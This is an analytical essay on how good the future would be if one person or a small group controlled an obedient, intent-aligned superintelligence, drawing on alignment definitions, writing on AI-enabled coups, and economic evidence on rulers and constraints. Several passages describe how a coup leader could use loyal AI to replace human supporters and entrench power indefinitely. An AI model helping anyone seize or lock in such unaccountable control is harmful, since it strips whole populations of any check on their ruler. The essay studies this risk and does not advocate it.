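# How good the future would be if a few people controlled aligned superintelligence

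## The question and the terms it needs

Narrow control of superintelligence is a hypothetical situation in which one person or a small group directs an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and nobody else can overrule them. The AI is aligned, meaning that it understands what its controller wants and does it. The controller, called the "ruler" here, could be a president, the chief executive of a company or a committee of five. The question is how good the resulting future would be, on average, across the people who might plausibly become the ruler and the many things each might do.

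Little has been written about what a ruler would do after seizing control of aligned superintelligence. More has been written about the separate questions of how likely anyone is to seize it and how to stop them. Seth Herd, who writes on AI alignment and takes a guardedly hopeful view, reports finding almost no other attempts at close analysis (*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, 2026). No ruler has ever held this kind of power, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from the record of past rulers, the psychology of power, and arguments about what people want once they lack nothing.

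### Intent alignment and value alignment

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the usual definition of an AI that obeys its controller. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he called an AI aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called this property by its fuller name, intent alignment.

The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or its ethics. Christiano gives the example of an AI that goes to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator really prefers oranges. The AI is still aligned because it was trying to do what the operator wanted. Better information would make it more useful but not more aligned. Christiano treats moral error in much the same way. His definition doesn't cover working out which thing is right, and it covers correcting an AI's moral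 mistakes only where that is part of trying to do what the operator wants.

A value-aligned AI, by contrast, acts on good values of its own and may refuse its controller. If a ruler ordered the abolition of every religion but one, a value-aligned AI would weigh the harm and might decline. An intent-aligned AI might ask whether the ruler had thought about the consequences, if it judged that the ruler would welcome the question, but it would then carry out the order. With an intent-aligned AI, any restraint has to come from the ruler, and so does any willingness to listen to advice.

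The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes the same distinction. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (Barak, 2025), he argues that intelligence and obedience are independent, so an AI could be capable of curing cancer and perfectly obedient without any love for humanity. He is optimistic that engineers will build such systems, but he considers excessive obedience one of the remaining dangers. His examples of people who worked for governments and disobeyed at important moments include Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by American intelligence, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a missile alarm as false in 1983. Barak doubts that any government would willingly deploy an AI that might behave as they did.

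There are practical reasons to take the obedient case seriously. Herd's *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* describes instruction-following as developers' main alignment target in practice, and Barak expects obedient systems to do the great majority of the world's AI work in the first years or decades of superintelligence.

Christiano considered the phrase "what H wants" in the definition even harder to pin down than "trying". It could mean a ruler's latest order, a settled wish that the order contradicts, or what the ruler would want after learning more and reflecting at length, called extrapolated volition. The same ruler could produce very different futures depending on which of these the AI served.

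### Who might hold control

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, name three groups as the most likely to stage a coup using advanced AI: leaders of frontier AI projects (those building the most capable systems), heads of state, and military officials. A company or a state can also be in control, but somebody inside it gives the instructions, so the question is still about particular people and whatever rules still bind them.

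The group may also shrink after it wins. Davidson and colleagues point out that a coup leader might need human supporters at first, but could later replace all of them, even their closest allies, with loyal AI and act entirely on their own will. The researchers think a coup in the country with the most advanced AI, currently the United States and possibly China in future, could extend to control over the rest of the world, and that the leader could use AI to preserve and pursue their goals indefinitely. In the most plausible cases, they think, the leader begins by seeking much less power than this, and the motive may as easily be ideology, or fear of a catastrophe if they hold back, as vanity.

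Few organisations lead AI development in late 2026. *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (Von Thun, 2026) names six firms behind the main personal AI agents: Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Google and Microsoft. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) argues that the real power is moving to Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, which control the infrastructure. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) cautions that the market's structure is not settled, so today's leaders are a poor guide to who would hold a superintelligence, or to whether any single organisation would.

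### The value scale

Averaging over possible futures requires a common scale. On the value scale, 1 is the best achievable future and 0 is an empty one, in which humanity dies out and nothing of value follows. Futures worse than the empty one have negative values.

*No Easy Eutopia*, by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025), uses gambles to define such numbers. A future is worth 0.5 if getting it for certain is as good as a coin toss between the best future and near-term extinction. It is worth 0.2 if getting it for certain is only as good as a one-in-five chance of the best future, with near-term extinction otherwise.

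The same method can value futures worse than extinction. The gamble now yields the best future with probability q and otherwise a bad future with value v. When q makes the gamble exactly as good as certain extinction, q × 1 + (1 − q) × v = 0, so v = −q / (1 − q). Values can therefore fall below −1, even though the maximum is 1. Someone who requires at least a 50% chance of the best future to accept the gamble values the bad future at −1, while someone who requires at least 90% values it at −9.

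Writers disagree about whether negative values deserve much room. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as the product of many factors, each between zero and one, to show how a few flaws can waste most of what was possible. Ten factors of 0.8 each, for example, give a value of about 0.11. A critical reply, *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures*, calls this a major mistake, because futures of negative value are easy to imagine and a product of positive factors cannot represent them. The criticism is serious for a question about rulers, because a ruler may want other people to suffer, and a scale that stopped at zero would rate a future where they do as no worse than an empty universe.

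Expected value is the average of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For example, a hypothetical ruler might have a 70% chance of producing a pleasant but limited future worth 0.3, a 20% chance of an excellent one worth 0.9, and a 10% chance of a cruel one worth −1. The expected value is 0.21 + 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.29. If the cruel future were worth −5 instead, the expected value would be −0.11, which is worse than an empty universe, worth 0. The expected value is negative whenever the cruel future is worth less than −3.9, even though this ruler has a 90% chance of producing a good future.

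Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that some moral views do not allow quantities of this kind, but they think a wide variety of views do, including some that do not judge acts by their consequences alone. People who accept the scale can still place the same future at very different points on it.

### Three different tests

People often call a future "good" without distinguishing three tests. The first is whether the future is better than extinction, which has a value of 0. The second is whether it is pleasant for the people living under the ruler's control. The third is whether it is close to the best achievable future, and Moorhouse and MacAskill set the threshold for this at 0.9. A future that passes the third test also passes the first, but otherwise passing one test is little indication that a future passes another.

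Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future they call common-sense utopia. At any time, a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it. They are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else, they bargain instead of going to war, and animals hardly suffer. This future easily passes the first two tests. But a galaxy full of flourishing lives could be billions of times more valuable than a future that never leaves the solar system, so on views where scale matters, a happy but small civilisation would score just above 0. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* observes that a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best is still not barren or hollow. Its joy would be real, and it could be vastly better than the present world.

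A future can also be worse than extinction even if it is pleasant for those alive. A ruler might keep every human in comfort while vast numbers of digital minds do the work and suffer. Some views in population ethics, the study of how to value populations of different sizes, allow this even when everyone is happy. On critical-level views, the value a life adds is its wellbeing minus some positive threshold, so a life below the threshold subtracts value. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a future of happy but very short-lived beings might then have negative value.

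The reverse combination matters most to anyone who expects to be among the subjects. Suppose a ruler discards the existing population and fills the galaxies with new beings who flourish. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, that future could come near 1, because the people wronged would be a tiny share of everyone who ever lives. Those people would have good reason to call it a catastrophe, and it would be one on many moral views.

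The first and third tests would be almost equivalent if the future had to be worth either close to nothing or one specific, very high amount. The paper *Beyond Existential Risk* from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls this claim Dichotomy. If it were true, a ruler who avoided a nearly worthless future would achieve one close to the best possible. Common-sense utopia is one reason to doubt it, since a ruler could achieve that, see that everybody was content and stop short of the best future.

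### What decides the result

Where a ruler's future falls on the scale depends on several things, beginning with selection. The struggle for control may favour callous people, or it may mostly favour able ones. Power then affects whoever wins, and writers disagree about whether secure power would make a person worse or better. A ruler with superintelligence would also not need subjects for labour, taxes or soldiers, as past rulers did. That need often restrained past rulers and sometimes gave them a motive to exploit their subjects.

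Abundance lets a ruler be generous while giving up almost nothing, which helps greatly if the ruler's unkindness came from scarcity. It doesn't help with a wish to stand above other people, because not everyone can come first however much there is, so status has to be considered separately. Reflection over decades or centuries of honest advice might improve a ruler's values, but the ruler might never ask for advice. Permanence, or lock-in, determines how much the earlier links matter, since a mistake that someone can still correct in a hundred years does far less harm than one that lasts as long as the stars. Cruelty determines how far below zero the worst cases go.

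### The main disputants

Tom Davidson, one of the three writers on AI-enabled coups, wrote *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a research note that he describes as rough. It leans towards the conclusion in its title, partly because people can be vengeful or sadistic in ways that an AI probably would not be. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), by Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argues that most people, including many we would call bad, would fill the universe with flourishing beings after enough reflection. The two essays conflict less than they seem to, because Davidson compares human rulers with AI ones and does not say that either is worse than an empty future, while Habryka mainly compares a future under human control with an empty one or one shaped by inhuman values. A commenter on Habryka's essay contradicts him directly by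 ranking Putin's control below extinction.

Also in 2026, Herd and a writer called cousin_it published a written debate on how risky it would be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people. Each privately sent the other a statement, then revised it to withstand the other's arguments and sent it again. After about ten rounds over roughly a month, both were content to publish, though they still disagreed. Cousin_it argues from history that people fare worse the more absolute the power over them, and would rather many people had AI. Herd replies that secure power would probably improve most people who held it, and that giving everyone an AI capable of taking over the world would be even more dangerous. By a "good" future he means one that the people living in it, and many thoughtful people today, would approve of, which is closest to the second test. Herd came to think that they had been making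 separate points as much as disagreeing. Both would prefer that nobody built superintelligence yet, or that its builders gave it good values instead of making it obey anyone.

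## How much rulers have shaped their subjects' lives

Cousin_it's historical case against narrow control assumes that a ruler's character and choices make a large difference to how people live. Writers have disputed this for two centuries. The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle saw world history as little more than the biographies of great men. Tolstoy and Marx thought that circumstances decided most events and that leaders had much less freedom than they imagined. The sociologist Max Weber thought individuals could matter a great deal, but only where bureaucracy and custom didn't constrain them. Economists have since tested these positions with data, and their results mostly support Weber's view.

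### Good rulers or good times

Comparing how countries did under different rulers doesn't show how much the rulers mattered, because good times help to keep rulers in office. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) cites research showing that coups are rarer when the economy is growing and that American presidents win re-election more often in a boom. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) found that, across about 125 countries, when growth was one percentage point lower, the probability that the country changed leader that year was half a percentage point higher. A ruler who presides over twenty prosperous years may therefore have lasted that long because of the prosperity, without having caused it.

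Rulers' reputations are unreliable for a similar reason. Historians may judge a king generously because his kingdom flourished, so good kings would appear to produce good reigns even if kings made no difference. To find out whether rulers matter, researchers need changes of ruler, or differences between rulers, that are unrelated to how the country was already doing.

### Chance deaths and royal marriages

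The economists Jones and Olken studied national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of a heart attack or plane crash is unrelated to the state of the economy. They left out assassinations, since an assassin may be reacting to conditions in the country. Their data covered 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 77 died in office from natural causes or accidents, and the growth records were good enough to study 57 of them.

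For each death they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, ignoring the year of the death itself. Growth always changes somewhat from one five-year period to the next, so the question was whether it changed more around these deaths than it usually did. Let σ be the ordinary year-to-year variation in growth, T the number of years in each period, and θ the effect on annual growth of a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality (roughly the gap between a typical leader and a noticeably better one). If one leader's quality tells nothing about the next one's, the change in growth around a death has a variance of

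2σ²/T + 2θ².

If leaders made no difference, only the first part would remain, and the ratio of the whole to the first part, J = 1 + Tθ²/σ², would equal 1. Jones and Olken found a ratio of 1.312. With T = 5 and σ = 6 percentage points, θ is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. Over ten years, that would make a country about 16% richer than it would otherwise have been.

Some of the leaders who died had been good for growth and others bad, so on average growth hardly changed after a death. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% after him. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash. But the average gain after an autocrat's death is only 0.4 percentage points in the 2005 version of the paper, and it doesn't differ significantly from the average change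 after a democrat's death. An early draft, Jones and Olken (2003), had reported a substantial improvement after autocrats' deaths.

Fifty-seven deaths is a small sample. The main test narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, although a second test, which ranks each change against other changes in the same country, passes it. "Leader quality" here means whatever made growth differ from one leader to the next, and nobody observed it directly. Successors were also not chosen at random, even though the timing of each death was random.

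*History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) avoids both limits by studying European monarchs from about 1000 to 1800. Under hereditary succession, an heir usually took the throne regardless of ability. Royal families also married their relatives for centuries without knowing that inbreeding could impair their children's mental ability, so the ability of heirs varied partly by genetic chance.

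The coefficient of inbreeding is the probability that a person's two copies of a gene both come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25% for a child of first cousins and 25% for a child of siblings. Carlos II of Spain, who didn't talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, had a coefficient of 25.36%. His parents were uncle and niece, which accounts for 12.5 percentage points, and the rest came from marriages between relatives in earlier generations. Spain declined under him. Carlos III, a later king from a different dynasty, had a coefficient of 3.9%, and historians regard him as one of the most successful rulers of his generation.

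To measure rulers' abilities, Ottinger and Voigtländer started from grades that the American biologist Frederick Adams Woods published in the early twentieth century. They measured a state's success by Woods's grade of its political and economic condition and by the changes in its territory and urban population during the reign. The sample covers 339 reigns in 13 states, and the ruler's coefficient of inbreeding is known for 238 of those reigns.

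A one-standard-deviation increase in inbreeding lowered the ruler's ability by 0.314 standard deviations and the state's performance grade by 0.253. If inbreeding harmed the state only by making the ruler less able, a one-standard-deviation increase in the ruler's ability raised that grade by 0.253 / 0.314, or about 0.8 standard deviations. By the same method, an abler ruler gained about 16% more territory and 14% more urban population over a reign.

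The weak point in this argument is the assumption that inbreeding affected states only through rulers' intellect. Inbreeding might also have affected rulers' temperament, though exploratory analysis by Ottinger and Voigtländer attributes about three-quarters of the effect to intellect and a much smaller part to traits such as emotional stability. Families might also have married relatives when their states were already in trouble, but this explanation is unlikely because the results hold when the researchers count only inbreeding from marriages before the parents' generation.

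Woods graded both the kings and their kingdoms, which could have biased the results. But his grades can't explain the results for territory and cities, and he believed that intermarriage among successful dynasties produced better rulers, which would have biased his grades in the opposite direction. The researchers also assigned their own grades to the rulers and states and reached similar results.

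A state can succeed without making its people happier. Abler monarchs gained urban population mostly by acquiring more cities, while the cities they already had grew no faster than under less able monarchs. People in conquered cities may not have felt better off. But abler monarchs did bring their subjects some benefits. They improved law and order, finances and living conditions. They also fought fewer foreign wars, though they won more of their battles.

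### Why so few individual leaders stand out

It is much harder to tell which particular leaders did good or harm. Easterly and Pennings tried to estimate how much each of about 650 leaders who had held office for at least three years contributed to economic growth. They could distinguish the effect from zero for only about 45 of them.

This is consistent with Jones and Olken. Easterly and Pennings assume that leaders differ in their effects, and their estimate of how much is similar to the earlier one. Jones and Olken could pool all 57 deaths because they asked whether growth changes unusually often when leaders change. To estimate a single leader's effect, researchers have only that leader's record, much of which is luck.

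Easterly and Pennings illustrate the problem with simulations based on realistic figures. Leaders' effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 points of growth, lasting differences between countries 1 point, and year-to-year luck 5 points. After six years in office, which is about the average, luck still has a standard deviation of 5/√6, or about 2 points. That is more than the variation due to leaders. The economists therefore count only part of a leader's record, the fraction

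ψ = 1.5² / (1.5² + 1² × (1 − γ) + 5²/T),

where T is now the leader's years in office and γ, about 0.57 on average, reflects how well growth under the country's other leaders reveals its lasting advantages. For six years in office, ψ is about a third. Suppose the economy grew three points faster under a leader than the country's other experience would suggest. The best estimate of the leader's own contribution is then about one point, with a 95% range from roughly −1.4 to 3.4. Even this impressive record is compatible with a leader who did some harm.

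Judging leaders by their raw growth records is less accurate than ignoring those records. In the simulations, the typical error was 3.2 points when using raw averages and 1.5 points when assuming that all leaders were equally good. The best method reduced the error only to 1.3 points.

The leader with the largest clearly positive effect was Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana. The most clearly negative was General Raoul Cédras, who overthrew Haiti's first democratically elected president and brought on foreign sanctions that crippled the economy. Different sources of growth data often produce different names, though. The estimates also don't rely on chance events, which make the other two studies persuasive about causes. The count of 45 comes from the 2020 paper, and the published version, Easterly and Pennings (2025), calculates the uncertainty differently. But it is still hard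 to judge a leader's effect from economic growth, which is a problem for anyone who would trust a national leader with superintelligence because the economy had done well under them.

### What constraints change

Jones and Olken found that a leader's personal influence on growth depended heavily on whether anyone could stop them. Their ratio J would be expected to equal 1 if leaders made no difference. It was 1.621 for the 29 autocrats who died in office, which corresponds to 2.1 percentage points of growth a year, and 1.000 for the 22 democratic leaders who did. Among the autocrats, the effect was strong for the nine who ruled without political parties and undetectable for the fifteen whose countries had them. It was also much stronger in autocracies without a legislature.

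Monarchs' ability also mattered more when their power was less limited. Ottinger and Voigtländer rated the limits on each monarch's power shortly before the reign began, using records of parliaments and other institutions. For unconstrained rulers, one standard deviation of ability added about 14% to their territory and 16% to its urban population. For rulers who faced substantial limits, the effect was close to zero. In England, the monarch's ability mattered before 1600 but not afterwards, as Parliament grew stronger. The estimate for constrained rulers is less secure than the main result, because inbreeding predicts ability only weakly in that part of the analysis. But the same pattern appears when inbreeding is compared directly with territory and urban population.

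Easterly and Pennings also estimate that leaders' effects on growth vary more in autocracies than in established democracies. But growth in autocracies is much more erratic, which makes a leader's effect harder to identify, so autocrats are no more likely than democratic leaders to be among the few with a clear effect.

It is also uncertain how little influence constrained leaders have. A sample of twenty-two deaths could be too small to reveal a moderate effect. When Jones and Olken used two other classifications of democracy, they found signs that democratic leaders mattered, though only with one of their tests and not consistently. The safest conclusion is that constraints reduce a leader's influence but may not eliminate it.

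Democratic institutions can limit good rulers as well as bad ones. Jones and Olken suggest that such institutions might have prevented Robert Mugabe's disastrous policies in Zimbabwe, but might also have obstructed Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore or Deng Xiaoping in China. The growth evidence therefore gives cousin_it only partial support. It shows that outcomes vary more under absolute rulers, but not that they are worse on average. Wider variation could still lower the expected value of the future, because the value scale has a maximum but no minimum.

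### Ability and values

A ruler's values are their aims, and their ability is how well they achieve them. The distinction matters because superintelligence would supply ability to whoever controlled it. Carlos II couldn't choose competent ministers or keep them in office. An intent-aligned superintelligence would have been a better administrator than any minister in history, and would have removed much of the difference between him and Carlos III. A ruler would no longer need to be gifted to run an economy well, though their judgement would still matter because they might refuse to ask for advice or to follow it.

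This greatly limits what we can learn about superintelligence from the royal evidence. Woods tried to leave moral qualities out of his grades for intellect, so Ottinger and Voigtländer mainly measured something a machine could provide. Their results may even be a warning. Abler monarchs enlarged their states, and superintelligence would make bad rulers more effective as well as good ones, so a ruler who wants to dominate other people would be more dangerous with it.

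Growth figures reflect both a ruler's ability and his values. Mao's forced collectivisation of agriculture probably held back China's economy. If he wanted prosperity and was mistaken about how to achieve it, honest advice from a superintelligence could have helped. If he valued collective farming for its own sake, or for the control it gave him, better advice would only have helped him pursue it more efficiently. Ayatollah Khomeini's values are easier to see. He described Iran's war with Iraq in strictly religious terms, which is said to have prevented peace negotiations for years. Better strategic advice might have helped him win more battles without making him want peace.

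The places that benefit under a ruler are more direct evidence of that ruler's preferences. In *Regional Favoritism* (2014), the economists Roland Hodler and Paul Raschky used satellite images of lights at night to estimate economic activity in 38,427 regions of 126 countries from 1992 to 2009. They found that a region was brighter while someone born there led the country. The favouritism was strongest where political institutions were weak and people had little education.

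*The Value of Democracy* (Burgess, Jedwab, Miguel and colleagues, 2015) found that Kenyan districts that shared the president's ethnicity received twice as much spending on roads and five times the length of new paved road between 1963 and 2011. This favouritism disappeared during periods of democracy. Jomo Kenyatta and Daniel arap Moi each governed both with and without multiparty competition. Since the same president behaved differently when the constraints changed, the difference can't simply be that democracies choose fairer people.

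These studies bear more directly on what a ruler would do with superintelligence, but they don't settle the question. A president who builds roads for his own ethnic group may care more about its members than about other citizens. He may also be rewarding supporters he needs to stay in power. Either motive could lead him to build the same roads, but only the first would remain if he no longer needed supporters. Kenya's budget was also limited, so building a road in one district usually left less money for another.

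### From past rulers to one without constraints

Rulers have more personal influence when they face fewer constraints, and this is the finding most likely to apply to a ruler with superintelligence. It appears among medieval kings and modern presidents, in territory, economic growth and roads. When fewer people can block a decision, more depends on whoever makes it, and under narrow control nobody could block one. The Kenyan evidence also suggests that a person who treats everyone fairly while others can remove them may stop doing so once nobody can.

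The effect of 2.1 points of growth a year probably understates how much would depend on a ruler who controlled a superintelligence. All the rulers in these studies needed officials to carry out their orders. Jones and Olken found no effect of leaders on growth in the poorest countries, and they speculate that weak or failed states may have left those leaders unable to accomplish much. A superintelligence would carry out orders far more thoroughly than any government has. People could also escape some of the effects of past rulers, as most Portuguese settlers did by fleeing Mozambique under Machel, but nobody could flee from a ruler who controlled the whole world.

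Death also limited how long past rulers could do harm. Deng's policies replaced Mao's within a few years of Mao's death, and Jones and Olken could measure the influence of leaders only because their successors governed differently. The study's figures therefore show the effect of having a bad ruler only for a limited time. If superintelligence allowed a ruler to govern indefinitely or to bind every successor, the harm would not end in the same way.

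These studies also leave out most of the ways such a ruler might help or hurt people. Jones and Olken found clear changes in inflation after autocrats died, but no unusual changes in civil or foreign wars, perhaps because wars are too rare for a sample of this size. Most of the modern evidence is about growth, which would depend much less on the ruler once a superintelligence could manage the economy. What the ruler wanted would matter more, and the best evidence on that is about roads and electric lights. A ruler with superintelligence could afford to pave roads in every district, but we can't infer from the Kenyan record whether he would, because no Kenyan president could afford to.

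## What changes when rulers no longer need their subjects

Kenya's presidents may have built roads partly to keep supporters they needed. Two theories explain how such a need can lead even a selfish ruler to provide public goods, such as law, roads and defence, that everyone can use. One theory is about the ruler's income and the other is about the ruler's supporters, but both assume that the ruler needs other people. That would no longer be true if the ruler's superintelligence could replace workers, soldiers and officials.

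### Why a bandit might settle down

In the 1920s, the warlords who controlled much of China taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. Yet most people under one of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he fought. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, explained why. Roving bandits take whatever they find, so people have little reason to produce anything. A "stationary bandit", who steals from the same people year after year, gets more if he takes only part of their income and keeps other thieves away. He also has a reason to forbid murder, since it leaves him fewer people to tax, and to pay for anything that brings in more tax than it costs.

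Some invented figures show how far this self-interest goes. Suppose a country produces 100 units of income without taxes, and each percentage point of tax discourages enough work to reduce income by 1.5 units. At a tax rate of t, the ruler collects

R = t × 100(1 − 1.5t).

Revenue is 14 units at a tax rate of 20% and 12.5 units at 50%. It peaks at about 16.7 units at a rate of one-third, when income has fallen to 50. Olson's selfish ruler chooses that rate because a higher one would bring in less.

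The ruler's share of income also determines what he builds. If he receives one-third of any increase, he spends on public goods only as long as each extra unit raises national income by at least three. He would pay 10 units for a canal that raised income by 40, because his share would be 13.3. He would not pay 10 for one that raised it by 20, because he would get back only 6.7, even though the country would gain twice the cost.

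Olson argued that a democratic majority would do better even if it were just as selfish, because its members also earn money in the market. Suppose they earn 60% of the country's income and set a tax of 20%, which they spend on themselves. They receive 20% of any increase in income through the tax and 60% of the remaining 80% directly, or 68% altogether. The second canal would bring them 13.6 units, so they would build it.

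Olson compared the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. He also thought security made autocrats better, because a ruler who expects to lose power soon gains most by seizing whatever he can. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that the theory treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximising business, which Stalin and Mao were not. Both needed their subjects' labour, yet pursued policies that killed millions of them. A ruler's self-interest therefore gives people some protection, but only if he cares enough about revenue.

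### Whose support the ruler needs

In selectorate theory, the winning coalition is the group whose support a ruler must keep to stay in office, and the selectorate is everyone who has a chance of joining that coalition (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001). In a democracy, nearly every adult belongs to the selectorate, and the winning coalition may include millions of voters. A military junta may depend on a few dozen officers.

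The number of supporters a ruler needs determines the cheapest way to keep them loyal. Suppose he has $100 million to spend, and a health programme costing that much would be worth $100 to each citizen. If he needs 100 supporters, he can give each of them $1 million, which they would much prefer to the programme. If he needs five million, he can give each of them only $20, and they would prefer the programme. A ruler who wants only to keep his job therefore hands out private rewards when he needs few supporters and provides public goods when he needs many.

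A small coalition drawn from a large selectorate is also easier to satisfy. Any supporter who helps a rival take over will probably have no place in the rival's coalition, so few supporters risk it. Bueno de Mesquita (2007) explains in *Leopold II and the Selectorate* that the ruler can then keep his coalition loyal with part of the budget and spend the rest as he likes. He says Lee Kuan Yew and Deng Xiaoping used this freedom for the public good, while Mao and Fidel Castro sincerely wanted to help the poor but had disastrous ideas about how to do it. In his view, most autocrats loot the state.

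Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone disputed the evidence for the theory, criticising the method used to separate the effect of coalition size from the effects of other features of democracy. In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted this criticism but maintained, after new tests, that coalition size predicts how many public goods a government provides.

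Later work within the same theory casts doubt on Olson's hope that secure rulers behave better. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita found that the longer leaders hold power, the fewer public goods and freedoms they provide, and the larger the share of private rewards in what they hand out. Bueno de Mesquita adds that new autocrats have reason to imitate democrats for their first year or two, while they are still vulnerable. A ruler's conduct just after taking control of a superintelligence might therefore reveal little about how they would behave later.

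### When machines do the work

Suppose Olson's ruler acquires machines that produce a million units of income by themselves, while his subjects still produce 50. The first canal used to pay for itself because farmers grew more and paid more tax. If machines can grow the same food more cheaply, the canal adds almost nothing to the ruler's income, and he loses the 10 units he spends on it. Schools and hospitals become a pure expense for the same reason. But he also has almost no reason to tax his subjects heavily, because even the heaviest possible tax would bring in only 16.7 units, less than 0.002% of what the machines produce.

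In selectorate theory, the winning coalition is the group whose support a ruler needs to stay in power. Here it would shrink to the ruler alone. He would not need to bribe generals or please voters, and could spend the economy's entire output as he liked. But the theory assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office, so it gives little basis for predicting what a leader would do if nobody could remove him.

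*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have served their citizens partly because they depended on them for labour, taxes and military service, and that people would lose this protection if they were no longer needed. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Governments that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictators had to avoid antagonising their own security forces, whose members could refuse orders or let others overthrow the government.

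The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe is in one way worse for ordinary people than narrow control. They expect companies and states to push humans aside largely because competitors would otherwise overtake them. A ruler with no rivals could look after everyone without the risk of being overtaken.

Needing their subjects has also given rulers reasons to hurt them. Rulers have forced people to work because they wanted the proceeds, and have tortured and executed opponents to frighten others who might rebel. A ruler whose machines did the work would gain nothing from forced labour. If AI could also detect and stop revolts before they began, he would have little use for terror. He might still restrict what people could say or where they could meet, but he would no longer need to do so to survive.

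A ruler's reasons to harm people might outlast his reasons to protect them. If AI replaced most workers before it could replace soldiers and police, the population would have little economic value but could still bring down the government. The ruler would have good reason to fear people and little reason to keep them healthy or educated. This period, before his power was secure, could be the most dangerous for his subjects.

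### Oil states as a partial comparison

The closest existing case is an autocracy funded by oil. A small workforce can produce most of the government's revenue, so the government depends much less on taxing everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on these "rentier states", where people who pay little tax take less part in politics and rulers use oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

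According to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, a leader facing a possible revolution can appease the population with more public goods or suppress freedoms, such as assembly and information, that help rebels organise. The choice depends partly on where the government gets its money. Summarising the result in his essay on Leopold, Bueno de Mesquita writes that leaders widen their coalitions only when they lack the resources to defeat the threat or buy it off. Leaders with plentiful natural resources are especially likely to narrow their coalitions instead.

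This is reasonable evidence that rulers become less accountable when they don't depend on taxes, but much weaker evidence about how well people would live. Qatar and Kuwait provide their citizens with generous public services, while Equatorial Guinea's oil has enriched its ruling family and left much of the population poor. Every oil state still needs soldiers and officials, and even the generous governments may be buying their citizens' loyalty, so we can't tell from these cases how rulers would treat people whose loyalty they didn't need. Countries with bad governments may also depend on oil because their other industries have failed, in which case the oil did not cause the bad government.

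### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and the personal owner of the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. Since he ruled both at the same time, his upbringing and personality can't explain the difference between them.

In Belgium, King Leopold II supported public works, compulsory primary education and votes for all adult men. Bueno de Mesquita writes that workers gained the right to strike in 1873. Leopold also supported an 1889 law that banned employing children under twelve and limited older children to twelve hours of work a day. In the Congo, his agents forced people to collect rubber, and they beat, mutilated or killed those who failed to meet their quotas. Bueno de Mesquita repeats an estimate that as many as ten million people may have been killed, although there was no earlier census to check it against.

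Cousin_it uses Leopold to argue that abuse depends mostly on the difference in power between ruler and ruled. Leopold's Belgian subjects had a constitution and a parliament, while his Congolese subjects had neither. Herd blames the rubber trade. He argues that Leopold's agents brutalised people to get something valuable from them, and that a ruler with superintelligence would have no such motive.

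Bueno de Mesquita mostly agrees with cousin_it. He thinks Leopold's rule in the Congo shows his real character better than his rule in Belgium, because Leopold inherited Belgium's institutions but could choose the Congo's. As evidence that racism was not the main cause of the brutality in the Congo, he points to Mobutu Sese Seko, who was Congolese and ruled the same country for about three decades, stole enormous sums and was responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths. But Mobutu had both few constraints and great mineral wealth, so we can't tell from his case whether power or profit mattered more.

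The way the terror worked supports Herd's argument. Members of Leopold's armed force earned low wages and relied on commissions for the wealth they delivered. They were also rewarded for killing supposed rebels, with severed hands as proof, so some mutilated people indiscriminately to earn more. A soldier told a Danish missionary that his superiors killed soldiers who failed to bring in rubber. Most of this cruelty would have had no purpose without the rubber. Some of it came from the way Leopold paid men he couldn't supervise, and a ruler with obedient AI would not need such payments.

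Leopold's loss of the colony in 1908 is better evidence for cousin_it's view. International outrage and the Belgian parliament forced him to hand it to the Belgian state. Bueno de Mesquita considers Belgian rule a significant improvement, though still bad by modern standards. The Congolese had gained no vote, and their land was still valuable. The main change was that their rulers now had to answer to people in Belgium and abroad, some of whom objected to atrocities. Under narrow control, the rulers would not have to answer to anyone.

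The Congo also shows that being needed is not enough to protect people. Leopold depended completely on Congolese labour, yet his system rewarded the maiming of workers, which Olson's theory implies the owner of a country should forbid. Belgian workers could strike and some Belgians could vote, but the Congolese could do neither, so Leopold's need for their labour only exposed them to violence.

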